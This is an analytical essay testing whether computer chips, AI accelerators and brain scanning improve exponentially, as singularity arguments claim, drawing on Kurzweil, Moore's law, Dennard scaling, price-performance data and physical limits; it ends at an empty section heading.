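# Are the technologies behind a technological singularity, such as computer chips and brain scanners, advancing exponentially?

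## What the claim says and how it can be tested

A technological singularity is a proposed point at which machine intelligence drives technological change faster than people can follow or predict. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg (2009) counted nine definitions in the literature and sorted the main ones into three groups: accelerating change in general, a horizon beyond which nobody can forecast, and an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines and intelligence rises rapidly in a self-reinforcing process.

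People still use the word "singularity" loosely. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and Elon Musk wrote much the same on X. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, pointed out that Altman means a transformation that begins while people remain in control and daily life seems normal. The version that made the term popular instead involves an unmistakable break.

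That popular version is based on measured trends. Computers have improved by a large percentage every year for decades, and its advocates say the other technologies a singularity would need, especially brain scanning, are improving in the same way. Anyone with the right figures can check whether they are.

### The argument from two trends

The best-known statement of the claim comes from the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. He began by plotting the computing speed that $1,000 bought, in constant dollars, for 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. It doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, covers only the last part of that record. Kurzweil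 expected Moore's law to end by 2019 but did not think this mattered much. In his account, each way of building computers, from electromechanical parts through vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, follows an S-curve, in which growth starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. Engineers move to a new method as the old one nears its limit, and the S-curves join into one long exponential.

Kurzweil named the general rule the law of accelerating returns. He argued that information technologies improve exponentially and that the rate of improvement itself rises. His model has three quantities: W, the knowledge of how to build computers; V, the computing power that a dollar buys; and N, total spending on computation. He assumes that computing power per dollar is proportional to knowledge (V = C₁W) and that people gain new knowledge in proportion to all the computing they do (dW/dt = C₂NV). Together,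 these assumptions give dW/dt = C₁C₂NW. If spending stays level, knowledge grows by a constant percentage each year. If spending grows exponentially, so does that percentage, and Kurzweil calls the result "double" exponential growth.

He then applied the law to brains. He estimated the capacity of a human brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second (100 billion neurons, 1,000 connections each, 200 calculations a second per connection) and forecast that $1,000 would buy that much computing around 2023. He granted that hardware alone would not think, and he thought the most compelling source for the software was the brain itself, which researchers would scan and copy. They could already slice and image a frozen brain, but too slowly. Scanners that work from outside the skull were gaining resolution with each generation, and he predicted that by 2030 robots the size of blood cells would scan living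 brains from inside. He cited the human genome project as a precedent, since it would have taken millennia at the speed of its first years but finished slightly ahead of schedule. On this argument, the two trends together lead to human-level machines, because better chips supply the computing and better scanners supply the design.

Kurzweil supported the computing half of the claim with 49 machines and a fitted formula, but relied on examples for the scanning half. In *Planning A Head*, a letter to *Scientific American*, Kurzweil (2003) wrote that the spatial and temporal resolution of brain scanning was improving "at an exponential pace", and cited one system, then in development, meant to resolve individual neurons in a cluster of up to 1,000. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) wrote that the resolution and bandwidth of brain scanning were doubling every year.

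Thomas McCabe (2008), in *Singularity Objections*, tried to make the case without Kurzweil's charts. His text, posted to the SL4 mailing list, pairs common objections with replies. He answered the objection that extrapolating graphs proves nothing by arguing that more processing power combined with better brain scanning "seems likely to produce artificial intelligence in the near future". He wrote that the top supercomputers already matched the brain's processing power by some estimates, and that one team had run a second's worth of a simulation as complex as half a mouse brain. If copying the brain failed, he argued, researchers could use cheap computing to evolve an artificial mind by selection, without understanding how it worked. He told people who thought Moore's law was slowing that transistor counts had kept up through 2007 and 2008, and that engineers expected at least another decade.

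McCabe's argument depends on something close to Kurzweil's predictions, although McCabe insisted that it doesn't depend on the predictions themselves. Without the graphs, the premise is only that computing and scanning are getting better, as most technologies are. A claim about the "near future" also requires a rate of improvement, and McCabe gave none for scanning.

### What "exponential" means

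A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same percentage in every period. If it starts at N₀ and grows by a fraction g each year, then after t years it stands at

N(t) = N₀(1 + g)^t

The doubling time T is the number of years after which (1 + g)^T = 2. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

For a falling cost the same arithmetic gives a halving time. Nothing in the definition requires g to be large. A savings account, a national economy and a chip industry can all grow exponentially, and over the 30 years or so that a forecast might cover they end up in very different places:

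| Doubling time | Growth per year | Increase over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100% | about 1.1 billion-fold |
| 2 years | 41% | about 33,000-fold |
| 7.4 years | 9.8% | about 17-fold |
| 23.4 years | 3% | about 2.4-fold |

Every row shows exponential growth. The first is the rate Kurzweil gave for brain scanning, the second is Moore's law, and the last is the growth of a healthy economy. Showing that a technology improves exponentially therefore establishes very little unless the rate is also given. Much of the loose argument about the singularity comes from treating the word "exponential" as if it specified a rate.

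Exponential growth appears as a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, where each equal step upward multiplies the quantity by the same factor, usually ten. The line is straight because log N(t) = log N₀ + t·log(1 + g), and its slope, log(1 + g), gives the growth rate g. The savings account's line is as straight as the one for computer chips, but much flatter.

Other kinds of growth bend on this chart. Linear growth adds a fixed amount each year, so its percentage rate falls as the total rises, and the line flattens. S-shaped, or logistic, growth follows the equation X′ = r(K − X)X, where K is a ceiling, so its percentage rate is r(K − X). When X reaches a tenth of the ceiling, that rate has fallen by only a tenth, too little to notice in scattered data. By the halfway point, it has fallen by half. People looking at the early part of an S-curve will therefore mistake it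 for an exponential. The physicist Theodore Modis argues in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that there are no true exponentials, only S-curves. Kurzweil agrees that any single method follows an S-curve, but he and Modis disagree about whether a successor always arrives in time.

Hyperbolic growth is faster than exponential growth. Sandberg discusses the equation X′ = gX^φ, in which the exponent φ determines the type of growth. Growth is exponential when φ = 1. When φ is above 1, growth is hyperbolic, meaning that the percentage rate rises as X rises and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. If φ = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a limited time. Mathematicians call this a singularity, but few people expect one to occur in reality. Sandberg thinks such an equation may fit the data for a while and then fail as factors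 outside the model take over. Kurzweil's double exponential lies between exponential and hyperbolic growth, because its percentage rate keeps rising but it never reaches infinity.

The Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten doubts that faster-than-exponential growth deserves much attention. He wrote in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a January 2018 post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, that virtually nothing in nature or society grows that way. The AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in a comment on the post, noting that annual human population growth rose over time from 0.001% to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. Economic output has grown roughly exponentially since 1950, but over the longer run its growth rate has risen too. Christiano's examples are good ones, so nobody can rule out a rising growth rate without checking the data.

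### Whether an exponential can explode

In his 2005 book, Kurzweil says that we are near the "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable and soon afterwards turns explosive. An exponential curve has no knee, because moving s years along it multiplies every value by (1 + g)^s, where g is the annual growth rate, and this has the same effect as changing the units on the vertical axis. The apparent bend on a chart with a linear vertical axis moves when the chart is redrawn with a later end date.

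Felten made the point with his hypothetical savings account, which pays 1% a year and doubles about every 70 years. In a second Princeton CITP post, he wrote that the account grows exponentially but he will never experience a "wealth explosion". Computing is remarkable for its rate of growth, which he put at 60% a year. Yet in his view, even the resulting ten-billion-fold gain had not changed the nature of human existence, because people don't value computing power for its own sake and get diminishing returns when they turn it into health or happiness. He wrote this before most of the AI systems that this computing has since made possible, so his example of computing's limited effect is now less convincing than his point about growth rates.

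The writer Kevin Kelly had made a similar argument in 2006, in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*. He called the singularity a phantom because, if it is the near-vertical stretch of an exponential on a chart with linear axes, it appears at whatever date the chart ends. If Benjamin Franklin had drawn the same graph in 1800, he would have concluded that the singularity was happening then.

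One piece of Kelly's evidence was flawed. He reproduced a chart from Kurzweil's book that plots the gaps between major events in evolution and technology, with both axes logarithmic and time counted backwards from the present. The journalist Kevin Drum had extended this version to the present day, where the line seemed to put the singularity now. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, correctly objected that a straight line can't be extended this way when the time axis is logarithmic. Extrapolation makes sense only on a linear time axis, and even then, he added, it requires checking that the methods needed to continue the trend exist and will not saturate.

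But Kurzweil agreed with Kelly on the main point, that exponential growth is smooth and looks the same everywhere. His metaphor, he wrote, was the event horizon of a black hole, past which it is hard to see, rather than infinity. He still called growth "explosive once the curve reaches transformative levels", and gave the example of the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. When it grew from 10,000 nodes to 20,000, then 40,000 and 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the network grew from 10 million nodes to 80 million along a curve of exactly the same shape, with far greater consequences.

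This reply is reasonable, but it implicitly concedes that the explosion comes from a threshold, a level at which the technology starts to do something new, rather than from the curve. The curve then helps only to estimate when the technology will reach that threshold. Advocates must separately argue that the threshold exists and estimate where it lies. Altman's account also has no special moment on the curve. He wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025 that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". In 2026, a reader objected to Kelly that the rules of a system can change abruptly while the underlying quantity changes smoothly. Kelly accepted the correction, replying that the older idea of a singularity was about that kind of change and that he had been as guilty as others of confusing it with an intelligence explosion.

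### The tests

If the shape of the curve settles so little, a claim of exponential progress in any one technology has to answer more specific questions.

1. Which quantity did people measure? In chess, computing power and the efficiency of programs both rose exponentially for more than 30 years, while playing strength on the Elo scale, the standard rating system, rose in a straight line, as Felten showed in his second Princeton CITP post. Whether progress was exponential depends on which of these one plots. Kurzweil's yearly doubling in scanning has a similar ambiguity. From 2005 to 2026 it amounts to a two-million-fold gain. If "resolution" means length, a scanner that could separate points a millimetre apart in 2005 should now separate points half a nanometre apart, a distance on the scale of atoms. If it means volume, the figure is about eight thousandths of a millimetre, roughly the size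 of a small cell.

2. Over how long, and from how many data points? Two points always make a straight line on a logarithmic chart. Long records also forgive errors that would ruin short ones. In a radio interview, Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), Kurzweil claimed a 75-quadrillion-fold gain in what a dollar of computing buys since 1939, although the two endpoints he gave differ by about 19 quadrillion. Across more than 80 years that slip changes the doubling time by only 4%. Across five years the same slip could turn stagnation into a boom.

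3. At what rate? A doubling time, or a halving time for costs, puts chips and scanners on one scale.

4. Has the rate changed? In 2001 Kurzweil stressed that his computing data did not form a straight line on a logarithmic chart but curved upward. The formula he fitted to them implies a doubling time of about 4.1 years in 1900, 1.2 years in 2000 and 0.9 years in 2023. In the 2024 interview he described "an absolutely straight line", and his endpoints work out to one doubling every year and a half or so. These are different claims about the same technology, and only the first is a law of *accelerating* returns.

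5. Did better technology produce the growth, or more money? Kurzweil told Science Friday that solar cells had become 99.7% cheaper since 1975 and that the energy they supply had risen two-million-fold. The fall in price means a halving about every six years. The rise in energy, if it covers the same period, means a doubling every two years and four months. Only the price is a measure of how good the technology has become, because the amount of energy also reflects how many panels people paid for. Spending can grow exponentially for a while, but it runs into budgets, and a trend that depends on it will slow when they do.

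6. How far away is the goal? This is where Kurzweil's threshold comes in. At a constant rate, the time needed is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings still to go, or T × log₂(goal/present level). A technology that must become 1,000 times better has ten doublings ahead of it. That takes about 20 years if it doubles every two years, 74 years if it doubles every 7.4 years, and more than two centuries at 3% a year.

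## Computer chips: transistor counts, clock speeds and the cost of computing

Computing has better historical records than any other technology in the argument for a singularity, and for several decades it improved about as fast as Kurzweil said. That improvement combined four trends that are usually described as one: chips held more transistors, and each transistor ran faster, used less power and cost less. The four trends moved together until about 2005 and have since diverged.

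### What Moore observed

In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, asked how many components a chip should hold to make each component as cheap as possible. Ilkka Tuomi's *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* reconstructs Moore's reasoning from the original papers. A simple chip cost nearly the same to make however many components it held, so adding components lowered the cost of each one. But a more complex chip was also more likely to have a fault, and past a certain point the losses from faulty chips outweighed the saving. The cheapest number per chip was about 10 components in 1962 and about 50 in 1965, and Moore expected it to reach 1,000 within five years. He also saw that the count on real chips had roughly doubled every year since 1959. If that continued, a chip in 1975 would hold 65,000 components.

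In 1975 Moore, by then at Intel, broke down the growth in components per chip into its causes. Chips had become about 20 times larger since 1959, and finer lines had packed about 32 times as many components into the same area, which together gave a factor of 640. He credited the remaining factor of 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning better layouts and better insulation between components. He thought designers had nearly exhausted such tricks, so he forecast that by the end of the decade the number of components would double only every two years. People now call this version Moore's law. Moore had also switched from counting components on the cheapest chip to counting them on the most complex one.

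Only the factor of 32 came from making components smaller. That is about one doubling every three years over the 16 years.

### Why smaller transistors were once better in every way

In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink a transistor and lower its voltage in the same proportion. Suppose they divide every length, and the voltage, by k. The transistor's area falls by k², and it switches k times as fast. The power it uses in switching is roughly

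P = CV²f

where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V is the voltage and f is the number of switches per second. C falls by k, V² falls by k² and f rises by k, so P falls by k². The area falls by the same factor, which means that each square millimetre of chip gives off as much heat as before.

Shrinking transistors' dimensions by a factor of k = 1.4 in one generation put twice as many in the same space and let them run 40% faster without extra heat. Engineers call this Dennard scaling, and it explains why computers for a time improved even faster than transistor counts did. Processing a square millimetre of silicon cost little more than before, so each transistor also became much cheaper.

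Voltage was the first part of the scheme to fail. A transistor switches on at a threshold voltage, and the current it leaks while off grows exponentially as designers lower that threshold. By the early 2000s, this leakage was wasting a large share of a chip's power. If V stays fixed, the same shrink leaves P unchanged, so twice as many transistors in the same area give off twice as much heat. In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, the Cambridge economists Diane Coyle and Lucy Hampton (2023) date the end of Dennard scaling to around 2004 and say clock speeds stalled soon afterwards.

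### Speed, count, density and cost since 2005

A chip's clock speed is the number of steps, or cycles, it completes per second. William Nordhaus's *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007) found that the median computer ran at 5.6 million cycles a second in the 1970s and at 1.8 billion in 2000–2006. Intel's fastest desktop processor reached 3.8 billion in 2004 and 6.2 billion in 2024, which is growth of 2.5% a year, or one doubling in 28 years. Designers instead used their extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on each chip. Having more cores helps only with work that a program can divide among them.

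Transistor counts kept rising, doubling about every two years on average from 1971 to 2026, the rate that Moore forecast in 1975. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,250 transistors in 1971. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, reports 80 billion for its H100 of 2022, 208 billion for Blackwell in 2024 and 336 billion for Rubin in 2026.

However, Blackwell's transistor count covers two pieces of silicon, called dies, while the H100's covers one. The machines that print circuits can expose only about 860 square millimetres at a time, and the H100 already fills most of that area, so a Blackwell package joins two dies with a very fast connection. The package has 2.6 times as many transistors as the H100, but the second die accounts for a factor of 2, leaving only 1.3 for progress in what fits on one die. The connection is a real advance, but much of the recent growth in transistors per package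 comes from using more silicon, which customers pay for.

Transistor density is a better measure of the manufacturing technology. Engineers kept it rising after 2005 by changing the transistor's shape, first to an upright fin with the gate on three sides and then to thin sheets that the gate surrounds completely. The gate turns the current on and off, and wrapping it around the channel that carries the current reduces leakage. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, uses the surrounding gate in its N2 process, which reached mass production around the end of 2025. Its successor, A14, is due in 2028. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026), A14 will fit 1.2 times as many transistors into a typical mixed chip as N2, and 1.23 times as many into pure logic circuits. Over about three years, that is growth of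 6% or 7% a year, at which density would double in 10 to 11 years. The A13 process, which follows in 2029, will take up another 6% less area, according to TSMC (2026).

Density is thus still growing exponentially, but less than a third as fast as from the shrinking that Moore measured in 1975. Speed and power use no longer improve together as they did under Dennard scaling. A customer moving from N2 to A14 can have either 10–15% more speed at the same power or 25–30% less power at the same speed.

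Cost per transistor seems to have stopped falling. In *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, the industry analyst Ben Bajarin (2026) modelled the manufacturing cost of a large AI die. He estimated that a billion transistors cost about $5.40 in TSMC's N5 process, which entered production in 2020, and will cost about $11 in A16, due in volume in 2027, a doubling in seven years. He built the model from incomplete data and is more confident in the upward trend than in the exact numbers. He says costs had been nearly flat for years before they began to rise. Daniel Sims, in *TSMC's 2nm wafer prices hit $30,000 as SRAM yields reportedly hit 90%*, cites another analysis in which cost per transistor had not fallen for over a decade.

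The evidence from the prices of wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips, is less certain. TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) gave two conflicting reports of the price of N2 wafers. One put it 10–20% above the previous generation's price of around $20,000, and the other put it more than 50% above. TSMC has said that N2 is about 1.15 times as dense as that generation. Cost per transistor would therefore stay roughly flat with the smaller price rise and go up by about 30% with the larger, rather than fall at its old rate.

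### What a computation has cost since 1850

Kurzweil ranked 49 machines by computing speed per dollar. They span five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits.

Nordhaus built a longer and more careful series, covering 253 devices and methods from 1850 to 2006, beginning with a clerk and a pencil. He measured performance relative to manual calculation, which he set at 1, roughly the ability to add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80. He rated early machines by how long they took to add, later ones by formulas that included memory and multiplication, and still later ones by standard tests on real programs, then linked these measures into one series. To calculate costs, he assumed 10% interest, 10% depreciation a year and 2,000 hours of use a year, and he included operating costs for many of the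 machines.

Chaining tests over a trillion-fold range could easily introduce errors, so Nordhaus had a 1.7-gigahertz Dell do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. By this direct test, the Dell was 470 billion times as powerful as a person, while the chained index gave 410 billion. The two figures are surprisingly close, although the direct test covers only arithmetic.

Nordhaus reports logarithmic growth rates. Coyle and Hampton, who extended his approach to 2022, report base-ten logarithms. The table converts both to ordinary percentages.

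| Series and period | Growth in computing per dollar, per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus, before 1945 | 0.6% | over a century |
| 1945–1955 | 57% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 53% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 44% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 24% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 110% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 84% | 1.1 years |
| Coyle and Hampton, 2000–2005 | 57% | 1.5 years |
| 2005–2015 | 23% | 3.4 years |
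| 2015–2022 | 3% | 21 years |

The pre-war figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Nordhaus found a sharp break around 1944, when electronic machines arrived, and called it the major surprise of his study. His result conflicts with Kurzweil's series, in which a doubling every three years from 1910 to 1950 gives a gain of about 10,000-fold. Nordhaus's fitted trend gives about 12-fold. Nordhaus's early data are poor, and estimates for the same machine can differ by a factor of three. A fitted trend can also smooth over a sudden jump. But these problems seem too small to explain a gap of nearly a thousandfold. Some of the gap probably comes from Kurzweil's choice of famous machines.

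The data from after the war fit Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns better. Growth in Nordhaus's data was faster after 1980 than before, as the law requires, though the growth rate fell for three decades before it rose. Someone looking at these data in 2001 had good reason to think that progress was speeding up.

The later figures show that central processors (CPUs), the general-purpose chips in most computers, have slowed a great deal, even after allowing for the data's limitations. Coyle and Hampton compared CPUs' test scores with their prices at release. Their series doesn't strictly continue Nordhaus's, since he priced whole computers and they priced chips, mostly for servers. Their figure of 3% a year for 2015–2022 also averages four tests that disagree. On one test, computing became more expensive, perhaps because AI had raised demand for chips that did well at the kind of arithmetic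 it measured. Shortages after 2020 also pushed prices up. The other three tests show an average gain of about 9% a year, a doubling time of nearly eight years. Graphics chips, the ancestors of today's AI accelerators, gained about 21% a year over the same period.

### Tuomi's objection

Writing in 2002, before most of this slowdown, Tuomi argued that Moore's law had never been valid. His first complaint was that people kept changing it. They turned Moore's claim about the cheapest chip into one about the most complex chip. In the 1980s people began to say that transistor counts doubled every 18 months. They later applied that figure to processing power, then to computing in general, then to the price of computing. Each of these claims needs its own evidence. Moore protested, "I never said 18 months. I said one year, and then two years". By his account, an Intel colleague got the 18 months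 by combining the two-year doubling in transistors with rising clock speeds.

He also complained that the data fit badly. The 64,000-component chip that seemed to confirm Moore's forecast in 1975 did not exist. Moore had in mind a 16,384-bit memory that Intel soon withdrew. Intel's processors doubled their transistor counts about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the 80386 and every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II. Some of the later jumps came from adding memory, which packs more tightly than logic. In 1998, for example, one Celeron processor went from 7.5 million transistors to 19 million within months because Intel had moved memory onto the chip.

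Transistor counts did not double every 18 months, as one version of Moore's law holds. Starting from 2,250 transistors in 1971, that rate predicts about 1.5 billion in 2000, but the Pentium 4 had 42 million. Doubling every two years predicts 52 million, by Tuomi's own calculation. That is too high by about a quarter, which is a small error after an 18,000-fold increase. The two-year version was therefore accurate over thirty years, although growth was irregular over any given five or ten.

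Ethan Mollick (2006) likewise found the praise for Moore's law "curiously out of place" given its performance. He also described how companies turned the law's predictions into production goals, and how meeting those goals then seemed to confirm the law. If so, the trend was regular partly because the industry worked to a shared timetable, which companies could fall behind if it became too expensive to keep.

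Kurzweil's 2012 reply to Modis, printed with *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, also answers much of Tuomi's case. He wrote that the number of transistors on a chip is specific to one technology and not a basic measure, and that the quantity that matters is calculations per second per constant dollar. This is a fair response to a dispute about Pentiums, but it commits him to the measure on which CPUs have slowed most. He also wrote that price-performance "has not shown any slow down" and was accelerating, citing a chart that ended in 2008. By Coyle and Hampton's estimates, the slowdown for CPUs had begun by then.

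### S-curves and successors

Modis expected transistor counts to follow an S-curve. An S-curve falls visibly below the matching exponential, by about 15%, when it reaches 13% of its ceiling. At that point, roughly a sevenfold increase remains. At the time, Moore expected three more generations of chips. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis concluded that transistors per microprocessor would rise at most eightfold from their 2012 level and reach a ceiling by the late 2020s.

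Transistor counts have already risen much further. Intel's Poulson processor, which Modis marked on his chart, had 3.1 billion transistors. Apple's M3 Max, a laptop processor from 2023, has 92 billion on a single die, about 30 times as many. Modis also cited the history of Moore's law, writing that its doubling time went from one year to 18 months and then to two years. If Moore's account is right, the 18-month figure came after the two-year one and described performance, so the change from 18 months to two years wasn't a slowdown.

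An S-curve now looks more plausible for transistor density. Density is now growing at about 30% of the rate that Moore measured for finer dimensions. If one logistic curve described the whole history, density would now be at about 70% of its limit, with half a doubling left. This estimate is crude, and a new way of building transistors would change it.

Kurzweil expects a new way of building chips, since his series already contains four changes of technology. Nordhaus's dates support him, because they show new technologies coming into use before the old ones disappeared. Vacuum tubes appear in the data in 1942, two years before relays drop out. Transistors appear in 1956, and tubes last until 1961. Microprocessors arrive in 1971, eight years before the older transistor machines disappear.

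The same record gives less support to the idea that each change of technology keeps growth accelerating. Before the 1940s, people moved from pencils to mechanical and then electromechanical calculators, but the cost of a computation fell little. Post-war progress was slowest in 1975–1985, while microprocessors were taking over, and fastest in a later decade, when the technology did not change.

In his 2005 book, Kurzweil named three-dimensional chips as the successor in the present transition. In 2012 he said they were under way, and manufacturers now stack memory in many layers beside AI processors. Stacking puts more transistors in a package, but manufacturers still have to make every layer. Bajarin notes that each added layer is another chance for a fault, so memory dies that pass inspection individually can still produce many failed stacks. Heat from the inner layers is also harder to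 remove. Graphics chips have improved price-performance more than stacking has, but they are a different arrangement of the same silicon transistors. Improvement in CPU price-performance has been slowing for about 20 years, and no replacement for the silicon transistor yet sells general-purpose computing more cheaply. A successor may still arrive, but previous successors were on the market before they were needed.

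### The rising cost of each doubling

Even when Moore's law held, sustaining it took more and more research. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb added up the leading semiconductor companies' research spending on chips and divided it by the average wage of highly skilled workers to get an "effective" number of researchers. By 2014 that number was 18 times its 1971 level. They assumed transistor density grew at a steady 35% a year, the logarithmic rate for doubling every two years, so each doubling needed 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s. Output per researcher therefore fell by nearly 7% a year, halving about every ten years.

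The calculation depends on which companies and spending it includes, since chip firms also do research unrelated to density. The figure is probably too low because it assumes steady growth. If density grew more slowly in the later years, each doubling needed even more people. Growth in density therefore depended on growth in research spending. Some economists use the same finding to argue against the idea of an intelligence explosion.

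Designing chips and building factories have also become more expensive. Moore wrote in 1979 that the cost of designing chips was doubling every two years. In the mid-1980s Intel stopped making standard memory chips, partly because staying in the business would have meant spending $400 million on new plants. Bajarin estimates that capacity for 50,000 wafers a month cost about $16 billion for N5 and costs $28–30 billion for N2 and A16. He thinks that without AI buyers willing to pay for expensive chips, chipmakers would have had to slow down much more.

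### How far the physics allows

Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 because he thought transistor features would be only a few atoms wide by then. They are not that small yet. The gates of the most advanced transistors are roughly 14 nanometres long, or about 60 silicon atoms, and process names such as "2 nanometre" do not give actual dimensions. Manufacturing cost and heat slowed the shrinking well before features reached the width of a few atoms.

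Doubling the density of transistors in a flat layer means dividing their lengths and widths by 1.4. When a gate is about 5 nanometres long, enough electrons begin to tunnel through the switched-off transistor to cause problems. If the whole transistor shrank in proportion, density could double about three more times before gates reached that length. It could double about nine times before gates were as short as a single repeating unit of the silicon crystal and could hardly work. At the pace planned for N2 to A14, three doublings would take more than 30 years. Stacking transistors could increase their total number without shrinking them.

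Energy sets a more general limit. In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An Nvidia H100 draws 700 watts and performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so each operation takes about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules. That is 240 million times the Landauer bound for one bit, so energy efficiency could double about 28 times before reaching the bound if each operation erased only one bit. But multiplying two numbers erases many bits. If an operation erases 1,000, efficiency can double only about 18 times.

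Real circuits will stop improving sooner, because they also lose energy in their wires and through leakage. Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) that chips of the present type could become about 200 times more efficient than they were in 2023, which is slightly less than eight doublings. TSMC's promised energy saving of 25–30% between N2 and A14 corresponds to a doubling of efficiency every six or seven years. At that rate, better manufacturing alone would take about 50 years to reach that limit. Better chip designs would shorten that time.

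In his reply to Modis, Kurzweil wrote that the physics of computation leaves room for a "trillions fold" improvement in price-performance. A trillion-fold improvement is about 40 doublings. A chip costs more than the electricity it uses, so the price of computing can fall without energy savings, but it can't fall below the cost of the electricity. Forty doublings would therefore probably require either far cheaper energy or reversible computers, which escape Landauer's bound by not erasing bits. Researchers have built experimental reversible circuits, but all mass-produced processors erase bits.

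## AI accelerators: what a dollar of computing buys

Progress in general-purpose processors has slowed, but AI developers mostly use other chips. An AI accelerator is a chip built or adapted for the arithmetic that AI models need, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, which was originally developed for video games. Google designs its own, the tensor processing unit, or TPU. Multiplying two tables takes many small calculations that don't depend on one another, so designers can fill a chip with simple arithmetic units and keep most of them in use. Extra transistors are therefore still useful, even though clock speeds have stalled.

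### Two measurements of price-performance

The research group Epoch AI has measured the price-performance of these chips in two different ways. For the older study, it merged two datasets into a list of 470 GPUs that AMD, Intel and Nvidia released between 2006 and 2021, then divided each chip's peak speed by its price. It measured speed in FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) per second, here on 32-bit numbers. In the fitted trend, price-performance doubles every 2.46 years (95% interval 2.24 to 2.72), which is growth of 33% a year.

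Researchers had used 26 of these GPUs to train well-known AI models. Price-performance in this group doubled every 2.07 years, but the doubling time for all 470 GPUs is well within the uncertainty interval of 1.54 to 3.13 years. Epoch also suspected that AI labs had moved to better chips over the years, which would make the trend steeper even if hardware wasn't improving any faster. Among the chips that offered the best value in each month, the doubling time was 2.95 years. Epoch considered about 2.5 years the most reliable figure. All of these rates are far slower than "Huang's law", the claim by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that GPUs improve 25-fold every five years, which would mean doubling every 13 months.

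The older study gave every model of chip equal weight, however few people bought it. In 2026 Epoch AI instead estimated what the average dollar bought. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025 it combined the sales, prices and peak speeds of 24 accelerators:

performance per dollar = Σ(performanceᵢ × unitsᵢ) / Σ(priceᵢ × unitsᵢ)

Here i stands for each chip, and "units" for the number sold. Adjusted for inflation, performance per dollar grew by 49% a year, doubling every 1.7 years. The 90% interval is 36% to 66% a year, or a doubling every 1.4 to 2.3 years. Comparing only the first quarter with the last gives about 40% a year, so the result depends noticeably on how the trend line is fitted to the 12 points.

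Together, the two studies do not establish the speed-up that Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns predicts, because Epoch changed the measure of performance as well as the weighting, and the newer rate lies within the older study's interval for AI chips.

### Growth in steps

The 49% is an average of two different periods. Price-performance grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year over the next 18 months as buyers switched to Blackwell, Nvidia's new generation of chips. Blackwell's share of spending rose from zero in the third quarter of 2024 to 47% two quarters later and 79% by the end of 2025. The estimated doubling time is therefore 12 years using only the first period and about one year using only the second.

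Epoch's method exaggerates the steps somewhat. It gave each chip a single price for the whole period, except for the H100, Nvidia's main chip before Blackwell. Discounts on other older chips therefore don't appear, and nearly all the measured improvement comes from buyers switching to different chips. Even so, new generations arrive every year or two, and three years of data cover only one complete changeover.

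A longer comparison evens out the steps. Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip from 2025, has about 200 times the performance of its P100 from 2016 and costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation. Dividing 200 by 5.5 gives 36, or 37 with Epoch's unrounded figures. The number of doublings is

log₂ 37 = ln 37 / ln 2 ≈ 5.2

and nine years divided by 5.2 is 1.7 years per doubling. This matches the rate from the sales data, although it rests on only two chips.

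Accelerators are improving quickly but are well behind Kurzweil's forecast that around 2023, $1,000 would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, enough to match a human brain. At the end of 2025, $1,000 spent on the average mix of AI chips bought about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, roughly a hundredth of that. In 2001 dollars, which were worth almost twice as much, $1,000 bought about a sixtieth. Reaching the forecast level would take six or seven more doublings, which at 1.7 years each would last until 2036–2038.

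### What the figures leave out or mix in

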